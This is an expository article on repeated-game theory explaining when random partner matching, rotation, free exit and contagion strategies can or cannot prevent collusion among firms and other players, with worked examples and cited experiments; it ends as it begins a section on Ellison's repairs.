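# Random matching as a safeguard against collusion in repeated games

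## Repeated games, collusion and the idea of drawing partners at random

In a repeated game, players face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what happened earlier. Game theorists use such games to explain how people who care only about their own payoff can cooperate without a contract or a court. The same theory explains collusion. Two firms that would undercut each other in a single encounter can keep prices high for years if each expects a price cut to start a price war.

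Random matching is meant to remove that expectation. Instead of keeping one partner, each player is randomly assigned a new one from a larger population every round, so a player who competes in one round will probably face someone else in the next. Whether this prevents collusion depends on who can still punish whom.

### The stage game

The game that players face in each round is called the stage game. It is usually the prisoner's dilemma, which is named after a story about two accomplices whom a district attorney questions separately. If both stay silent, the attorney can convict them only on a minor charge. But each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

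Most theorists label the two actions "cooperate" (C) and "defect" (D). When the subject is collusion, "collude" and "compete" are plainer names for the same letters. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, writes the payoffs like this, with the row player's first:

| | Partner colludes (C) | Partner competes (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Collude (C)** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1+g |
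| **Compete (D)** | 1+g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

Each player gets 0 if both compete and 1 if both collude. The temptation g is the extra payoff from competing against a partner who colludes, and ℓ is the loss from colluding with a partner who competes. Both are positive, so a player does better by competing whatever the partner does. The condition g < 1+ℓ ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always colluding. Any prisoner's dilemma can be put on this scale by subtracting the payoff from mutual competition from all four payoffs, then dividing by the difference between the original payoffs from mutual collusion and mutual competition.

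The payoff table doesn't distinguish collusion from cooperation, because it includes only the two players' payoffs and leaves out the customers who pay the high price. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), which made the repeated prisoner's dilemma famous outside economics, makes this point about business collusion and about corruption, most of which is welcome only to the participants. The book also describes how small units that faced each other for long stretches in the trenches of the First World War often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. This was cooperation for the soldiers, but it looked more like collusion to the high commands whose orders they were violating.

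Every theorem about how a group can sustain cooperation also applies to collusion. The conditions that help villagers keep their wells in repair can also help firms keep prices high, which a competition authority wants to prevent.

### What a fixed pair needs in order to collude

Two players who meet once will both compete. If they meet repeatedly and both reason it through, they will collude only if there is no known last round. When they know which round is last, neither has a motive to collude in it, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

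In an open-ended game, the central quantity is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. Axelrod gives two reasons why δ is below 1: people prefer payoffs sooner, and the relationship may end before the next round. A payoff of 1 in this round and every later one is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9. The discount factor applies per round, not per unit of calendar time, so two firms that bid against each other every month have a higher δ than two equally patient firms that bid against each other every other year.

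A strategy specifies an action after every history that a player might observe. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weak test, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the player making it would rather not carry out. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that don't arise when all players follow their strategies.

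Random matching adds a further difficulty because players see only their own encounters and have to guess at the rest. The appropriate concept is therefore sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be optimal at every point given the player's beliefs about what has happened elsewhere. Those beliefs must be the limit of what a player would infer if everyone made small, independent mistakes. A player whose first partner competes must therefore believe that only this partner made a mistake, not that the whole population has turned competitive.

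The simplest threat is grim trigger: collude at first and for as long as both players have colluded, and after any other outcome compete forever. Suppose the partner follows it. Colluding throughout is worth 1/(1−δ). Competing now brings 1+g once and 0 in every later round, since the partner will compete from then on and the best answer to that is to compete too. Collusion therefore pays if

1/(1−δ) ≥ 1+g, or equivalently **g ≤ δ/(1−δ)**.

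The left side of the second inequality is the gain from competing today, and the right side is the value of all the collusion that competing destroys, one unit per round starting next round. Solving for the discount factor gives δ ≥ g/(1+g). The threat is credible because once both players compete, neither can gain by colluding alone. It is also the harshest available, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments. A player can always secure 0 by competing, so no punishment can push the payoff lower. Therefore, if grim trigger cannot sustain steady collusion between a fixed pair, no milder punishment can.

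*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) reports an experiment in which students at the University of Pittsburgh played a prisoner's dilemma, some with fixed partners and some with random ones. Two colluders earned 20 cents each, and two competitors earned 10 cents each. A competitor matched with a colluder earned 30 cents, and the colluder earned nothing. After each round a computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and the game continued if the number was 90 or lower. This continuation probability of 0.9 acts as a discount factor of 0.9 and makes a game last ten rounds on average.

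Subtracting 10 from each payoff and dividing by 10 turns 20, 30, 10 and 0 into 1, 2, 0 and −1. Hence g = ℓ = 1, and a fixed pair needs only δ ≥ 0.5 to sustain collusion, well below the actual value of 0.9. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, a student who always colludes can expect to earn 200 cents, while one who competes from the start can expect 120, with 30 in the first round and 90 after that.

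Collusion is possible when the condition holds, but it does not always happen. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers, all with fixed pairs or single encounters. By the seventh game, 49 percent of subjects colluded in the opening round where the condition held, compared with 14 percent where it failed. Even where it held, about half of the subjects still passed up an equilibrium that would have paid both sides more.

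Part of the reason is ℓ, which the condition omits because it assumes the partner plays grim trigger. Real players cannot be sure of that. If the partner is instead equally likely to always compete or to play grim trigger, then grim trigger does at least as well as constant competition only if 1/(1−δ) − ℓ ≥ 1+g. This gives a stricter threshold, δ ≥ (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ), which is two thirds in the Pittsburgh game, still well below 0.9. Meeting this threshold does not guarantee collusion, and in the pooled data only 56 percent colluded in games that met it.

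Patience makes other outcomes possible besides steady mutual collusion, and the folk theorem gives the general result. A set of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it, and individually rational if it gives every player at least what that player can secure alone, which in the prisoner's dilemma is 0. If everyone observes every action (perfect monitoring) and the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs is not degenerate, then any payoffs in the interior of that set can be achieved in a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided δ is close enough to 1. As Wolitzky recounts, Friedman proved an early version in 1971, using the threat of a permanent return to the stage game's own equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Maskin proved the general version in 1986. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, and the theorem offers no way of choosing among them all.

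### Drawing partners at random

If players collude because they expect to meet again, an obvious countermeasure is to keep them apart. Axelrod proposed a similar measure for military procurement. The American government would pick two companies to compete in developing a new aircraft. Because aerospace firms tended to specialise in planes for either the Air Force or the Navy, the same firms kept facing each other in the final round. Axelrod advised reducing the specialisation, or compensating for it, so that the same pair would meet less often. If their next meeting were far enough away, tacit collusion would no longer be stable.

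The reasoning is sound for the model behind it, in which players know nothing about each other except their own past dealings. Axelrod explicitly excludes reputations formed by watching someone deal with third parties. If players can form such reputations, keeping pairs apart may no longer be enough to prevent collusion.

Experimental economists use random matching for a different reason: they want subjects to gain experience with a game without turning the session into one long interaction with the same partner. Duffy and Ochs trace this concern back to John Nash, who objected that an early prisoner's dilemma experiment by Flood and Dresher, which ran for 100 trials, "really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game". The standard remedy is to re-pair the subjects after each round.

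Wolitzky credits the formal model to Rosenthal (1979), in *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents*. Rosenthal's players go through a series of games in which both the game and the opponents may change. They act on stationary Markovian hypotheses about their opponents, meaning they assume that the probabilities of an opponent's next action depend only on the current state and do not change over time. Rosenthal then studies what happens when these hypotheses must be correct on average and the players' actions must be optimal given the hypotheses. Later theorists kept the changing opponents but let a player's strategy depend on everything the player has experienced.

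The standard version is uniform random matching. In every round, a population of N players, where N is even, splits into pairs, and each player is equally likely to be paired with any of the other N−1. At the end of the round, players learn what their own partner did and nothing about the other pairs. Duffy and Ochs used groups of 14 and 6, so the chance of facing the same person two rounds in a row was 1 in 13 in the larger groups and 1 in 5 in the smaller ones.

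The effect of random matching depends heavily on whether players recognise each other. Under anonymous matching, a player doesn't know who the partner is and so must choose one action for every possible partner. Under non-anonymous matching, the player sees the partner's identity before acting and can hold a separate policy for each of the N−1 others, colluding with one firm while competing with another. Laboratory subjects are usually anonymous, but firms bidding for contracts generally are not. Wolitzky regards anonymity as more a theoretical benchmark than a realistic description of large groups.

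A large population does not by itself prevent collusion. With perfect monitoring, the grim-trigger condition has the same form for a thousand players as for two. According to Duffy and Ochs's summary, Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) goes further and shows that if everyone can observe who has competed, players who change partners can sustain the same payoffs as players with fixed partners. Random matching can therefore obstruct collusion only by keeping players from seeing what others have done or from responding in time.

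### Who can still punish a competitor

The most direct punishment comes from the partner who was wronged. If players recognise each other, that partner can remember the wrong and compete when the two next meet. The population then amounts to a collection of two-player games with grim trigger in each, and whether collusion lasts depends on how soon a given pair is likely to meet again.

If a cheater and their victim are unlikely to meet again soon, the punishment has to come from people who were not harmed. Economists call this community enforcement, and Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, explains why it is hard. A stranger must know that their new partner deserves punishment. Someone else must also know if the stranger fails to punish, because otherwise the stranger has no reason to do it. The same problem then applies to that other person.

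Strangers can still enforce collusion by punishing without knowing whom they punish. Under a contagion strategy, a player whose partner competes instead of colluding competes with everyone afterwards, and the behaviour spreads from pair to pair until it reaches the player who started it. Kandori showed that this threat can sustain collusion among anonymous players, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made the construction less fragile. Ellison also noted that re-pairing anonymous subjects in the laboratory might therefore not turn a session into a series of separate games.

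The alternative is to give strangers information. A buyer and a seller on eBay may deal with each other only once, but a seller who cheats gets a bad rating that later buyers can read before they trade. In Kandori's version, each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by a fixed rule. With these labels, Kandori recovered a folk theorem for partners who change every round.

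## Punishment by the same partner: population size, sampling rate and length of pairings

Suppose that players recognise each other but don't pass on news or react to what happens between other players, so that only the victim punishes a player who competes. The players can then use what Wolitzky calls bilateral trigger strategies, in which each plays grim trigger separately with each of the N−1 others.

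### Population size

Consider a player who faces firm B in this round. Competing brings an extra g today. From the next round on, B will compete whenever the two meet, so the player loses 1 at each of those meetings. Nothing else changes, because the other N−2 players know nothing about it. In any later round the chance of meeting B is 1/(N−1), so the expected loss in that round is also 1/(N−1). The weights of all later rounds add up to δ/(1−δ). Collusion therefore survives if

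**g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] · 1/(N−1)**.

This is the fixed-pair condition with the right side divided by the number of possible partners. As with a fixed pair, if grim trigger cannot sustain steady collusion, no other pairwise punishment can.

In the Pittsburgh game, where g = 1 and δ = 0.9, δ/(1−δ) is 9, so collusion survives in populations of up to 10. If Duffy and Ochs's students had been able to recognise each other, pairwise punishment could have sustained collusion in the groups of 6 but not in the groups of 14. With 1,000 players, δ would have to be at least 0.999.

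The inequality can be calculated directly from grim trigger. Wolitzky's survey gives a looser version, that bilateral trigger strategies are an equilibrium if (1−δ)N is small. The two agree because, for a large population of patient players, the inequality is roughly (1−δ)N ≤ 1/g.

The folk theorem holds the number of players fixed while δ approaches 1, which hides this dependence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, point out that players can be patient but not patient relative to the size of their group. With a δ of 0.99, a fixed pair can resist any temptation g up to 99. Among 1,000 players, the same δ gives (1−δ)N = 10, and pairwise punishment fails once g exceeds about 0.1. When (1−δ)N is large, even a small share of players who always compete rules out collusion based only on players' own encounters, a result known as an anti-folk theorem.

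Sugaya and Wolitzky find a similar ratio in a different model, in which everyone sees the same noisy signal of what the group has done. Collusion is impossible in this model if (1−δ)N is large relative to the information the signal carries each round. They cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has government approval and more than 7,000 members, as a large cartel that holds together. It monitors each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules. If the producers had to rely on pairwise revenge after random encounters, they would need a δ of about 0.9999 to sustain collusion against a temptation of 1.

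### Playing rarely and having many partners

A procurement office may invite only a few of its registered suppliers to bid for each contract. Let q be the share of the population that plays in a given round. A player takes part with probability q and then faces any particular other player with probability 1/(N−1), so a given pair meets with probability q/(N−1). The same calculation as before gives

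**g ≤ [δ/(1−δ)] · q/(N−1)**.

A low q makes collusion harder, but it would do so for a fixed pair too. To see how much random matching adds, compare the lowest δ that sustains collusion in four cases, all with g = 1:

| | Plays every round (q = 1) | Plays one round in ten (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed partner** | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| **Random partner, N = 100** | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The differences are easier to see in δ/(1−δ), the total weight of all future rounds. For a fixed pair that plays every round, it must be at least 1. This minimum rises to 10 if the pair plays only one round in ten, to 99 if each player instead has 99 possible partners, and to 990 if both conditions hold. Comparing a large pool that plays rarely with a fixed pair that plays every round therefore credits random matching with a factor of ten that is due to the low sampling rate.

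Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions across multiple games*, study teams whose members get a chance to cooperate with probability p in each round. Cooperation is worth c to each member, and the temptation to let the others down is d. The team can sustain cooperation if d ≤ [δ/(1−δ)]·p·c. Setting c = 1 and p = q gives the condition for a fixed pair with sampling rate q. Dividing the right-hand side by N−1 extends the condition to random matching.

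Their model also suggests why a low sampling rate can protect less than it appears to. Two road builders who seldom bid against each other for roads may also meet when they bid for bridges. In the model, at most one opportunity arises per round, and a player who competes in one kind of game loses the partner's cooperation in all of them. The combined value of all future dealings therefore deters cheating, and an office that looks only at road contracts will underestimate it. This effect depends on the opportunities arising at different times. Wolitzky recounts a theorem by Bernheim and Whinston (1990) that firms that meet in several identical markets at the same time find collusion no easier than in one, because a firm that cheats can cheat in all of them at once.

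### Meetings per year

Wolitzky interprets (1−δ)N by noting that δ rises when rounds come closer together. Suppose players discount the future at an annual rate r and a round takes place every Δ years. Then δ = e^(−rΔ), which is close to 1 − rΔ when rounds are frequent. If everyone plays in every round, a given pair meets 1/(Δ(N−1)) times a year on average, or about r/[(1−δ)N]. A large (1−δ)N thus means a given pair meets rarely relative to how fast its members discount the future.

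With a sampling rate, the pair meets m = q/(Δ(N−1)) times a year. Since δ/(1−δ) is about 1/(rΔ), the pairwise condition becomes approximately

**g ≤ m/r**.

Population size, sampling rate and the time between rounds matter only through m. For example, if an office invites half as many suppliers to each auction but holds twice as many auctions, m stays the same.

Suppose r is 10 percent and g = 1. Collusion then survives if a given pair meets, on average, at least once every ten years. With 100 suppliers and a sampling rate of 0.1, a given pair meets about once in 83 years if auctions are monthly, which is far too rarely to sustain collusion, and about once in 2.7 years if they are daily, which is often enough.

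Frequent rounds help colluders only if δ reflects the passage of time. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, so playing faster would not have made the students more patient. Players must also see clearly what their partner did. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2007 theorem by Sannikov and Skrzypacz that collusion becomes impossible when firms act very frequently and observe each other only through continuous random noise.

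### Pairs that stay together for a while

Many organisations keep pairs together for a while before rematching them. Let s be the probability that a pair stays together for the next round. Rematching pricing algorithms more often lowers s. Assume that former partners never meet again and that new partners trust each other from the start.

A player who competes gains g and then loses 1 in every later round that the pair survives. The pair is still together after one round with probability s, after two with probability s², and so on. The total loss is δs + (δs)² + …, so collusion survives if

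**g ≤ δs/(1−δs)**.

Rounds after the break-up don't affect the comparison, because a cheater does as well as anyone else from then on. The formula follows from a result of Bendor and colleagues, who show that breaking up teams with probability r per round (here r = 1−s) has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from δ to (1−r)δ.

Collusion in the Pittsburgh game requires δs to be at least 0.5, so s must be at least 0.56. At that minimum, a pairing lasts 1/(1−s) = 2.25 rounds on average. Because the temptation to defect is modest, partners must rotate very quickly to prevent collusion.

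If rematching is fast enough, it works no matter how patient the players are. Even as δ approaches 1, the condition requires s to exceed g/(1+g), which means pairings must last more than 1+g rounds on average. Under the population condition, by contrast, a high enough δ can make up for any finite N, because two players who recognise each other will eventually meet again.

Bendor and colleagues exclude those later meetings by assuming a continuum of workers. They also assume that no information spreads between teams and that only current teammates can punish, and they note that these conditions fit large organisations best. In a small group, the formula makes rotation look more effective than it is. Suppose that in each round the whole group either keeps its current pairs, with probability s, or draws new ones at random, and that victims remember. The chance of facing a particular victim is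 then s times the previous round's chance, plus (1−s)/(N−1). Adding up the discounted chances gives

g ≤ [δs + (1−s)·δ/((1−δ)(N−1))] / (1−δs).

With s = 0 this is the population condition, and with a very large N it is the persistence condition. In a group of 14 with the Pittsburgh payoffs, s only needs to be 0.28, half the value needed when break-ups erase all memory.

Collusion also requires that partners not know when their pairing will end, because a known last round undoes collusion in a pairing just as it does in a whole game. Players who think this through cannot sustain collusion in a pairing known to last 100 rounds, but they can in one that ends at random after 2.25 rounds on average. An organisation that rotates staff to prevent collusion therefore has a reason to announce the rotation dates.

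Punishment by third parties can sustain cooperation in the last round of a pairing. Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, study pairs that stay together for exactly T rounds before the whole group is re-paired. In their strategy, a player whose partner competes in the last round then competes in the last round of every later pairing, and this behaviour spreads through the group. This punishment occurs only once every T rounds, so longer pairings require more patience. If pairings of one round need a δ of 0.8, pairings of four rounds need the fourth root of 0.8, about 0.95.

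### Breaking up harmful collusion but not useful cooperation

Rotation does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for trusting a partner. Police officers who back each other up in danger may also keep quiet about each other's bribes. Bendor and colleagues ask when some rate of rotation can stop the harmful kind of cooperation and preserve the useful kind, assuming that team members settle on the equilibrium that is best for them. Such a rate exists if and only if three conditions hold:

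- The temptation to let a partner down is smaller in useful situations than in harmful ones.
- Useful situations alone would sustain cooperation in a team that stayed together.
- Useful situations are frequent and valuable enough relative to harmful ones. In symbols, p_G·c_G/(p_B·c_B) > d_G/(d_B−d_G), where G stands for the useful (good) game and B for the harmful (bad) one.

Suppose δ = 0.9 and cooperation is worth 1 in both kinds of situation. Useful situations arise in half of all rounds and carry a temptation of 1, while harmful ones arise in a quarter of rounds and carry a temptation of 4. A permanent team then cooperates in both. If we replace δ with δs in the formulas, we find that teams that last between about 4 and 15 rounds on average cooperate only in the useful situations. Teams with a shorter average duration don't cooperate at all.

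Policing may well fail the first condition, because backing up a partner can mean risking one's life, while keeping quiet about a bribe may require little sacrifice. The organisation must then either tolerate some corruption or give up the useful cooperation as well.

### When players can leave

So far, a cheater has had to stay with the victim until chance separates them. If players can leave at will, they can cheat, leave and start again with a partner who doesn't know they cheated. A player who does this in every round earns 1+g each time, compared with 1 for a player who colludes. Wolitzky notes that, as a result, the whole population cannot collude in every round if it is large and partners don't know each other's history.

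Players can still collude most of the time if new relationships start badly. Suppose that new partners compete with each other for T rounds and collude after that, and that either of them leaves if the other departs from this plan. A player who cheats during the collusive phase gains g today but has to go through T unprofitable rounds with the next partner. Collusion survives if

**g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δ^T**.

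This rearranges a theorem in Wolitzky's survey, which uses a player's probability of surviving to the next round in place of δ. In the Pittsburgh game, a cheater would lose 0.9 with one starting round, which is less than the temptation of 1, and 1.71 with two, so T = 2 is enough. Very patient players need only slightly more than g rounds.

As T grows, the right side approaches δ/(1−δ), the limit for a fixed pair. Collusion therefore remains possible at every temptation strictly below that limit, even when players are free to leave. But honest players now bear the punishment in advance. With two starting rounds, a new relationship in the Pittsburgh game is worth 8.1 instead of 10.

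This loss becomes large when pairs also break up by chance. In the same calculation, δs then replaces δ in the sum. The Pittsburgh game requires s to be at least 0.56 for collusion when players cannot leave, so s = 0.6 is just enough. If players can leave, the starting phase must last four rounds at that value of s. Only 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, of pairs will have been together that long at any given time, so 87 percent will be competing. Adding free exit to random break-ups therefore prevents most of the collusion that would be possible with break-ups alone.

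Wolitzky's survey describes other ways to make a new relationship less attractive. Carmichael and MacLeod (1997) point to ceremonial gifts, such as wedding rings, which use up money at the start. Ghosh and Ray (1996) show that having committed competitors among the unmatched players can have a similar effect, because a player who leaves a good partner may be paired with one. If there are neither too few nor too many committed competitors, the other players can sometimes collude from the first round.

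### Repeated games with restarts

*Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Berker and Conitzer, 2024) extends the idea to games with more than two actions. All players follow the same planned sequence of actions, which begins with a period of low payoffs called the hazing period. If one partner deviates, the other leaves, and both start the sequence again with someone new. No harsher punishment is available, because a player facing one would leave.

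In the main example, two partners can each earn 4, 5 or 8 per round, depending on how far they cooperate. A player can get 14 by cheating a partner who cooperates fully. Suppose they spend one round at 4 and one at 5 before moving to 8 for good. A player who has to restart then loses (8−4) + (8−5) = 7, more than the 6 gained by taking 14 instead of 8. If they skip the round at 5, restarting loses a player only 4, and someone who cheats every second round averages (4+14)/2 = 9 rather than 8.

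For very patient players, the general rule is that at every step, the total payoff lost in earlier steps must exceed what a player could gain by deviating now, with both measured against the final payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, each starting round loses 1, so the rule is T > g. With more actions, finding the sufficient opening that loses the least is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but Berker and Conitzer give algorithms that run quickly in practice.

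Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, drop the requirement that both partners do the same thing. In one of their games, partners who take turns exploiting each other average 8.5 per round, compared with 8 if they always cooperate. The assumption g < 1+ℓ excludes such cases from the standard prisoner's dilemma, but it may well not hold for firms that take turns winning contracts.

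Fleischmann and colleagues also show that a starting phase can sustain the agreed plan if some pair of actions leaves both players with less than their long-run average from the plan, even when each responds as profitably as possible to the other's action. No starting phase can sustain the plan if every pair of actions lets at least one player earn more than that average. Mutual competition in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, since the best response to a competitor yields 0 and collusion yields 1.

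These results all assume that the whole population already follows the same plan. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies whether a population would arrive at one. In its model, each player plays a fixed sequence of m actions, then repeats the last one forever. Sequences that earn more than average spread, and the others decline. For very patient players, a stable collusive sequence must begin with at least g+1 rounds of competition, rounded down. When g = 1, as in the calculation above, that is two rounds, so constant competition is the only equilibrium if sequences have only two actions.

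Longer sequences make collusion easier to reach. One strategy is to compete until the last step of the sequence and then collude for good. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which also give g = 1, the formula of Russell and colleagues implies that very patient players who always compete gain ground on players using this strategy only if they outnumber them by more than 2(m−2) to 1, where m is the number of actions in the sequence. This threshold is 2 to 1 for sequences of three actions and 16 to 1 for sequences of ten. Russell and colleagues also find that strategies that compete for longer than necessary before colluding attract populations from a wider range of starting points than the most profitable strategies do. A population that learns to collude in this way is therefore likely to spend more rounds competing than it has to.

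## Punishment that spreads through strangers

Pairwise punishment fails when players cannot recognise each other, or when the population is so large that the same two players rarely meet again. Contagion requires neither recognition nor a second meeting, because a player who has been cheated starts competing with everyone. In the original version, from Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, both the cheater and the victim make this switch permanently. Random matching makes the two unlikely to meet again, but it also spreads the punishment through the population.

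### How fast competition spreads

Let x(t) be the number of competitors t rounds after the first player cheats, so that x(0) = 1. Each competitor meets a colluder with probability (N−x)/(N−1), and each such meeting creates one new competitor. On average, therefore,

**x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t)·(N−x(t))/(N−1)**.

| Rounds after the first cheating | N = 14 | N = 30 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
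| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 31.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 27.5 | 62.2 |
| 8 | 14 | 30 | 226.8 |
| 10 | 14 | 30 | 643.0 |
| 12 | 14 | 30 | 983.9 |
| 14 | 14 | 30 | 1,000 |

These figures are expected values. The formula feeds each round's average into the next round and ignores chance variation around it.

At first the number of competitors almost doubles every round. Camera and Gioffré (2014) point out in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that it cannot more than double, because each competitor meets only one player per round. Growth slows later because competitors increasingly meet each other. Competition takes about 6 rounds to reach everyone in a group of 14 and about 14 rounds in a population of 1,000.

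### When cheating pays

A player who cheats once should go on competing, at least while the punishment lasts. The cheater then earns 1+g from every colluder they meet and 0 from every competitor. To find the value of cheating, multiply 1+g by the chance of meeting a colluder in each round, discount, and add up. Colluding throughout is worth 1/(1−δ), as before. With g = 1, as in the Pittsburgh game, the expected values are:

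| | Cheating, N = 14 | Cheating, N = 30 | Cheating, N = 1,000 | Always colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.9** | 6.1 | 7.6 | 12.6 | 10 |
| **δ = 0.95** | 6.6 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 20 |

At δ = 0.9, contagion deters cheating in the two smaller groups but not among 1,000 players. At δ = 0.95, it deters cheating in all three. Contagion can therefore sustain collusion in the Pittsburgh groups of 14, which were too large for pairwise punishment, even among students who don't know whom they are facing.

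Using averages slightly overstates the punishment, because chance variation slows the spread. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculated exact probabilities for a population of 12. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1, their figures imply that cheating is worth 5.90, while the formula above gives 5.82. The error is far too small to change any comparison in the table.

Camera and Gioffré express the same condition through the contact rate, the discounted share of future rounds in which a cheater meets a colluder. Collusion survives if the contact rate is at most 1/(1+g). For 12 players and δ = 0.9, the rate is 0.295, so contagion can deter a temptation g of up to about 2.4. The limit is 0.8 for pairwise punishment in the same population and 9 for a fixed pair.

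### Why a large population helps so little

In a population of N, a cheater can expect to meet at most log₂N colluders in total. Let p be the chance of meeting a colluder in a given round. The formula multiplies the number of competitors by 1+p in that round, and over the whole episode these factors must multiply to N. Since 1+p is at least 2^p for p between 0 and 1, the values of p add up to no more than log₂N. In a population of 1,000, where log₂N is about 10, a cheater meets 9.6 colluders on average before none are left.

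As a rough approximation, then, a cheater earns 1+g for T = log₂N rounds and nothing afterwards. This is worth (1+g)(1−δ^T)/(1−δ), and comparing it with 1/(1−δ) gives the condition

**δ^T ≥ g/(1+g), with T ≈ log₂N**.

A fixed pair needs δ ≥ g/(1+g), which is the same condition with T = 1. Contagion therefore works like a delayed grim trigger, and the delay grows by only one round each time the population doubles.

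The lowest δ that sustains collusion at g = 1 shows how much this matters. The contagion column uses the expected values from the recurrence, except in the last row, which uses the approximation.

| Population | Pairwise punishment | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.967 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.97 |

Wolitzky states the general result that everyone following the contagion strategy is a Nash equilibrium if (1−δ)·log N is small, whereas pairwise punishment needs (1−δ)·N to be small. The order of the limits still matters, because sufficiently patient players can collude for any fixed N, but for any fixed δ below 1, players gain by cheating once N is large enough. However, a population has to be enormous before its size alone stops patient players from colluding.

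No scheme based on pairwise meetings can do much better than the logarithm, because the number of players affected by a deviation can at most double each round. If log N is much larger than the number of rounds that players care about, a cheater will probably never meet anyone affected by the cheating, even indirectly.

### Playing rarely

If each player takes part in a round only with probability q, a competitor has fewer chances to affect others. The spread becomes

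**x(t+1) = x(t) + q·x(t)·(N−x(t))/(N−1)**.

With q = 0.1, the number of competitors initially grows by 10 percent per round, doubling in about seven rounds. Making the population ten times larger adds only a little over three doublings.

In the population of 1,000 with δ = 0.95, contagion deters cheating if everyone plays every round. If players take part in only half of the rounds, colluding throughout is worth 1 + 0.5·0.95/0.05 = 10.5 to a player who is taking part in the current round. Cheating is worth about 12.0, so collusion fails.

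A low q does not always prevent collusion, however. Pairwise punishment fails in the earlier example of 100 suppliers, who each take part in one monthly auction in ten and discount the future at 10 percent a year. But contagion reaches half of them after about 40 auctions, a little over three years. A cheater can expect to meet only about five colluders. Those meetings are worth less than 11 at g = 1, even before discounting, while continued collusion is worth about 13.

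The office could do better by spreading the same number of invitations over 1,000 suppliers, which would make the population ten times larger and lower q from 0.1 to 0.01. Contagion would then take around 50 years to reach half of the suppliers, and cheating would be profitable. Almost all of this protection against collusion comes from the lower q. If the office also held ten times as many auctions, each supplier would bid as often as before and most of the protection would disappear.

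### Whether victims would carry out the punishment

The calculation so far assumes that a victim responds by competing with everyone. This assumption is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but in a sequential equilibrium the victim must also want to punish, which is harder to ensure.

Suppose A cheats B in the first round of a game with a large population. B must believe that A is the only player who has cheated, since mistakes are independent. If B competes in the next round, as the strategy prescribes, B gains g from a partner who almost certainly colludes, but also turns that partner into a competitor. There will then be four competitors after that round, compared with three if B colludes once more.

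Starting from three competitors instead of four delays the spread by log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 rounds. To a very patient player, each round of delay is worth 1+g, the payoff from meeting one more colluder. By continuing to collude, B loses g today but later gains about 0.4·(1+g), so B prefers to collude if g is below roughly 0.7. When the temptation g is small, cheating is easy to deter, but victims also have little reason to punish it.

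Kandori's theorem solves this problem by requiring a large ℓ, the loss from colluding with a competitor. B has a 1/(N−1) chance of meeting A again, and by colluding then, B would lose ℓ without slowing the contagion. Pei (2023) states the result in *Lecture 16*: for every g and N, there are values of ℓ and δ above which the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium. Camera and Gioffré show that ℓ ≥ N−2 is always enough, whatever the discount factor and however many players are already competing. This bound is 12 for a group of 14 and 998 for a population of 1,000. To meet it in the larger population, a player would have to lose as much from colluding with a competitor once as 998 rounds of collusion bring in, which Pei reasonably considers implausible.

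This bound covers the worst case, and many games need a much smaller ℓ. In Duffy and Xie's exact figures for 12 players, with δ = 0.9 and g = ℓ, plain contagion is a sequential equilibrium when g is between about 0.41 and 2.39. Above that range players would cheat, and below it a victim would rather slow the spread than punish.

In the Pittsburgh game, g and ℓ are both 1. Duffy and Ochs checked in an appendix that their parameters satisfy both conditions at δ = 0.9 for every even population from 2 to 30. They stopped at 30 because their laboratory had 30 computers, not because contagion fails in larger populations. The expected values suggest that contagion would deter cheating up to about 130 players. Punishment would still be credible at that size, because a victim who colluded once more would give up 1 and gain only about 0.5 from the slower spread.

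### Ellison's two repairs

A theory that works only for some values of ℓ does not show whether contagion can sustain collusion in general. Ellison answered this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by making the punishment milder.

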